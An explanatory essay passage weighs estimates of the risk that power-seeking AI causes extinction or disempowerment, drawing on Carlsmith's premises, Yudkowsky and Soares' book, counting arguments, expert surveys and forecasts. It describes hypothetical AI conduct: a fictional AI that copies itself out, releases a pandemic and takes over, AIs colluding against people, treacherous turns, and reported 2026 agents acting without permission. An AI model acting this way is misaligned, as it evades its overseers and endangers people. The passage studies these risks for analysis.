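The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known step-by-step estimate of the risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. He asked how likely such systems were to destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

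| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
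| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave only 40% to the claim about difficulty, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems and expected lawsuits and regulation to make companies careful. He also gave a 40% chance that $1 trillion of damage would lead to people losing all power. He thought that much damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina did, might still leave people able to respond.

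He had little confidence in the total. It ranged from about 0.1% with optimistic inputs to 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The increase could partly reflect faster progress in AI. Companies now compete to build capable agents, and if we treat the first two premises as certain, his other four probabilities multiply to 9.9%.

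The estimate is about people losing power, which they might survive. It also leaves out disasters in which people misuse AI or no AI seeks power, so Critch's scenario, in which a web of companies gradually uses up the farmland, might not count.

### Do many premises make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky has criticised arguments that multiply the probabilities of several steps for what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone unwilling to call any step more than 80% likely can give the conclusion of a six-step argument a probability of at most 26%, however good the argument is. Small errors in the individual steps also compound. If each of Carlsmith's probabilities were ten percentage points higher (with the last one capped at 100%), the total would be 13% instead of 5%.

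People may also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AIs had already done $1 trillion of damage, alignment would have proved difficult and governments would probably have ignored some warnings, so a total loss of control would be more likely than it seems today. A catastrophe could happen even if one premise were false, for example if somebody built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity.

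Carlsmith discussed these problems himself. He rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also pointed out that when an argument has few premises, it is easier to overlook how many separate things must happen before the catastrophe does. The bias is a good reason to check each probability carefully, but it doesn't show that the true figure is higher. Thorstad's doubts about how much power AIs would seek point to a lower one.

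### The case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares think that nearly every path from superintelligence leads to extinction. In their 2025 book, they claim that if anybody builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Because this claim is conditional, someone could accept it and still expect to survive because governments will ban the technology, as the book recommends.

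Kraus's Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), sets out their reasoning. They argue that training an AI to succeed also trains it to want things, but that nobody can predict what it will want. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and those people went on to invent ice cream and Doritos. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might end up wanting something that only resembled helpfulness during training. Since it could think much faster than people and invent technologies they don't understand, people fighting it would be as outmatched as cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army.

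The book illustrates this with a story about an AI called Sable. It steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. It then covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. Because the pandemic comes before most of the expansion, many people in the story die before they could run out of food or land.

Kraus first questions whether alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares claim. Unlike evolution, AI training has engineers who can stop the process, run tests and make changes. Developers could also use AIs to help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any AI able to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is clever enough to help and still safe enough to use.

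Another reviewer objected that ice cream isn't a very alien thing to like, since people evolved to enjoy sweet berries. By this analogy, an AI might have slightly odd goals but not bizarre ones. The objection is fair, but slightly odd goals may be bad enough. For example, an AI plant manager whose only flaw is that it cares about output and ignores the nearby river could let the plant pollute it.

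Kraus also doubts that a misaligned AI would necessarily win. Sable succeeds partly because its developers ignore warning signs, such as the AI starting to think in a language they can't interpret. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories could have stopped it, and so could other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to control the other AIs either, so the AIs might side with one another against us. So whether other AIs would protect people depends largely on how hard alignment is.

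Finally, Kraus asks what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis at the start of the story, yet its developers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful regulation of AI. Kraus considered this implausible, and events have partly supported him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had called for ways to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic had also taken steps to pause some training while they investigated agents that had acted without permission. But OpenAI had started training a much more powerful model in August, so alarm does not necessarily stop companies from building more powerful systems.

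The book became a bestseller and, according to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, received both prominent endorsements and many negative reviews. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that the book was better than reviews had led him to expect, though he remains far too uncertain to argue for any particular level of risk. He warns against dismissing the danger with the first objections that come to mind, because most of them have well-known replies.

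Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. To reach that figure through Kraus's three questions, someone would have to give about 99.8% to the pessimistic answer each time, assuming the previous answers were also pessimistic. Someone who gave 90% each time would get 73%. The multiple-stage fallacy could make 73% too low, but it doesn't justify 99.8% confidence about three unsettled questions.

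### Counting possible goals

Some of this confidence comes from a counting argument. Most possible goals have nothing to do with people, and because a treacherous turn is possible, good behaviour in training doesn't show which goal an AI has. Suppose a million possible goals would all produce the same good behaviour, and only a thousand of them include human welfare. If training were equally likely to produce any of the million, the chance of getting one that includes human welfare would be 0.1%.

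In 2024 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that if this kind of reasoning were sound, it would also show that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network trained to recognise handwritten digits must label 10,000 new images. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them, all compatible with perfect answers on the training images, and nearly all of them get about nine images in ten wrong. Someone who reasoned by counting would therefore expect the network to do no better than guessing, but good networks label more than 99% of new digits correctly.

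Defenders of the counting argument, including Evan Hubinger, now the alignment science lead at Anthropic, answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted the possible settings of a network's internal connections instead of its possible outputs. Far more settings produce simple rules than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks can learn to recognise digits. It might still predict bad goals, because "maximise output" is simpler than "maximise output and protect everything people value".

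This argument is better, but it depends on which goals are simple for a network to learn, which nobody knows how to measure. A language model already contains a detailed representation of what people value, so a goal that refers to this representation might be simple to add, even though human values are complicated.

The digit example has a weakness too, because new digits look much like old ones. The CoinRun agent also did well until researchers moved the coin. A superintelligence would face many situations unlike anything in its training. We can therefore learn little about the risk by counting goals unless we also know which goals training tends to produce and how those goals carry over to new situations.

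### What surveys have asked

In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Nolan reports a median answer of 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, of whom 1,321 answered the general question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some people gave very high figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents in 2023 saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

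The general question had no deadline, and it combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Someone who expected people to live comfortably under AI rule could give the same answer as someone who expected everyone to starve. Answers also depend on who is asked. The median answer to a similar question among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk was about 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that AI surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and that different wordings can produce very different answers.

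The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament asked about human extinction, which meant fewer than 5,000 survivors according to *The Extinction Tournament*. It also asked about a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction from AI alone, Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* gives 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

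The newest large forecasting panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), used the same definition of catastrophe. Its AI experts gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In a separate poll in February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting of existential-risk specialists estimated the chance of either extinction or permanent disempowerment.

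| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| Experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 | An AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2026 | The same, if progress is slow | 2% |
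| AI experts, 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| Existential-risk specialists, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

The specialists' figure is the highest in the table partly because their question included disempowerment. They were also a self-selected group, since people who think the risk is negligible rarely choose to work on it.

Discussion doesn't seem to remove these differences. The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to discuss their differences. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues note that months of structured discussion between the groups produced little agreement.

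Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a much more alarming result in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carry on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

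But "catastrophe" had a much lower threshold here: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something intangible, such as democracy. The category with the highest figure also combined misuse, misalignment and accidents. If the 18 risks were independent, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The overlap between the 18 risks explains part of the difference, but the two panels probably also had different views.

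Apparently none of these surveys asked how likely people are to die because machines take their land or overheat the planet. In their questions about deaths, a famine caused by solar panels would count the same as an engineered pandemic. Saeri and colleagues included environmental harm among their 24 risks, but their severity scale didn't directly count harm to animals. An AI that fed everyone but destroyed the forests could therefore get a low severity score.

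### Estimates by individuals

In September 2026 Hubinger wrote that he thought AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. This estimate is unusually specific because it gives a deadline and a clear outcome, although it doesn't specify how people would die. Other well-known estimates are harder to compare. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes besides extinction.

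Paul Christiano's estimates from 2023 vary widely with the outcome in question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 46%, which was his probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of most people dying because of one at 11%. The figures differ because he thought that a takeover might not kill most people and that people could ruin their future in other ways. In September 2026 he wrote that he expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better alignment. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) adds that he saw a "meaningful risk" of this happening very soon.

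Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that exchanging probabilities of doom is useful. He quotes Hinton's own remark that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. He also points out that even an accurate forecast can miss what matters. One computer company carefully predicted the demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would want mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a government can't use a single probability of doom to decide whether to protect farmland or guard against pandemics.

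Even a rough estimate of the probability can help people decide how much effort the problem deserves. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. Even if this figure were a hundred times too high, they would save over 80,000.

### Combining takeover with lethal expansion

No survey gives a separate estimate of the chance that industrial expansion by an AI would kill a large share of humanity, so we have to estimate it in two parts. Let T be the chance of an AI takeover, and L the chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity if a takeover happens. The chance of both is T × L.

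For T, a sceptic might choose 1%, and someone much more pessimistic than Carlsmith might choose 50%. The middle value, 10%, is close to Carlsmith's revised figure. For L, the middle value of 25% is Greenblatt's estimate. Someone who expects nearly all AIs to care slightly about people might choose 5%, and someone who expects almost none to care might choose 85%.

| Chance of takeover | L = 5% | L = 25% | L = 85% |
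|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 42.5% |

The highest result is 850 times the lowest, so the middle figure of 2.5% illustrates the method but deserves little trust as a forecast.

The two inputs are also related, because both takeover and lethal expansion become more likely if training tends to produce AIs with no concern for people. If you think the most optimistic and most pessimistic views in the table are equally likely to be right, your estimate should be the average of 0.05% and 42.5%, which is about 21%. Averaging the inputs first and then multiplying 25.5% by 45% would give only about 11%.

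Expansion could also kill people without a takeover, as in Critch's production web. If the chance of takeover is 10%, and there is a 1% chance of lethal expansion when no takeover happens, the middle figure would rise from 2.5% to 3.4%. All these figures leave out people whom AIs kill during the takeover.

Ecosystems need a separate value of L, which should be higher than the one for people because an AI might shelter people and let most other species die. If expansion ruined most ecosystems after half of all takeovers, which is only a guess, the middle figure would be 5%, twice the figure for people.

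### Does the record on AI progress matter?

Forecasters have often underestimated AI. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, and AI won gold that year. Researchers have also brought their forecasts forward. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a similar survey in 2023.

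The speed of AI progress matters because experts consider rapid progress more dangerous. In the 2026 panel, assuming rapid progress raised the estimated chance of an AI-related catastrophe from 2% to 10% by 2100, and from 0.08% to 1% by 2030. Both optimists and pessimists said the risk was higher because governments and society would have less time to adapt. A forecaster who considered only two scenarios, rapid and slower progress, and thought them equally likely would estimate a 6% chance by 2100. Becoming certain of rapid progress would raise that estimate to 10%.

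So correcting the mistake about speed would less than double the estimate, leaving it far below Yudkowsky's. The correction would have a larger effect only if forecasters had also misjudged how dangerous very capable AI would be, and their record on mathematics competitions is little evidence of whether they did. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's early results in 2025 and found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

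Forecasts of disaster can also be too high because people respond to danger. Carlsmith thinks that in 1950 he would have overestimated how many countries would get nuclear weapons and how much those weapons would be used. Some members of the 2026 panel expected early AI disasters to lead to protective laws before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, is part of a project that may provide better evidence. According to Harford, its AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Observers can check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens and learn something about the larger ones. This would work well for accidents, but less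 well for a treacherous turn, which might come without any small disasters first.
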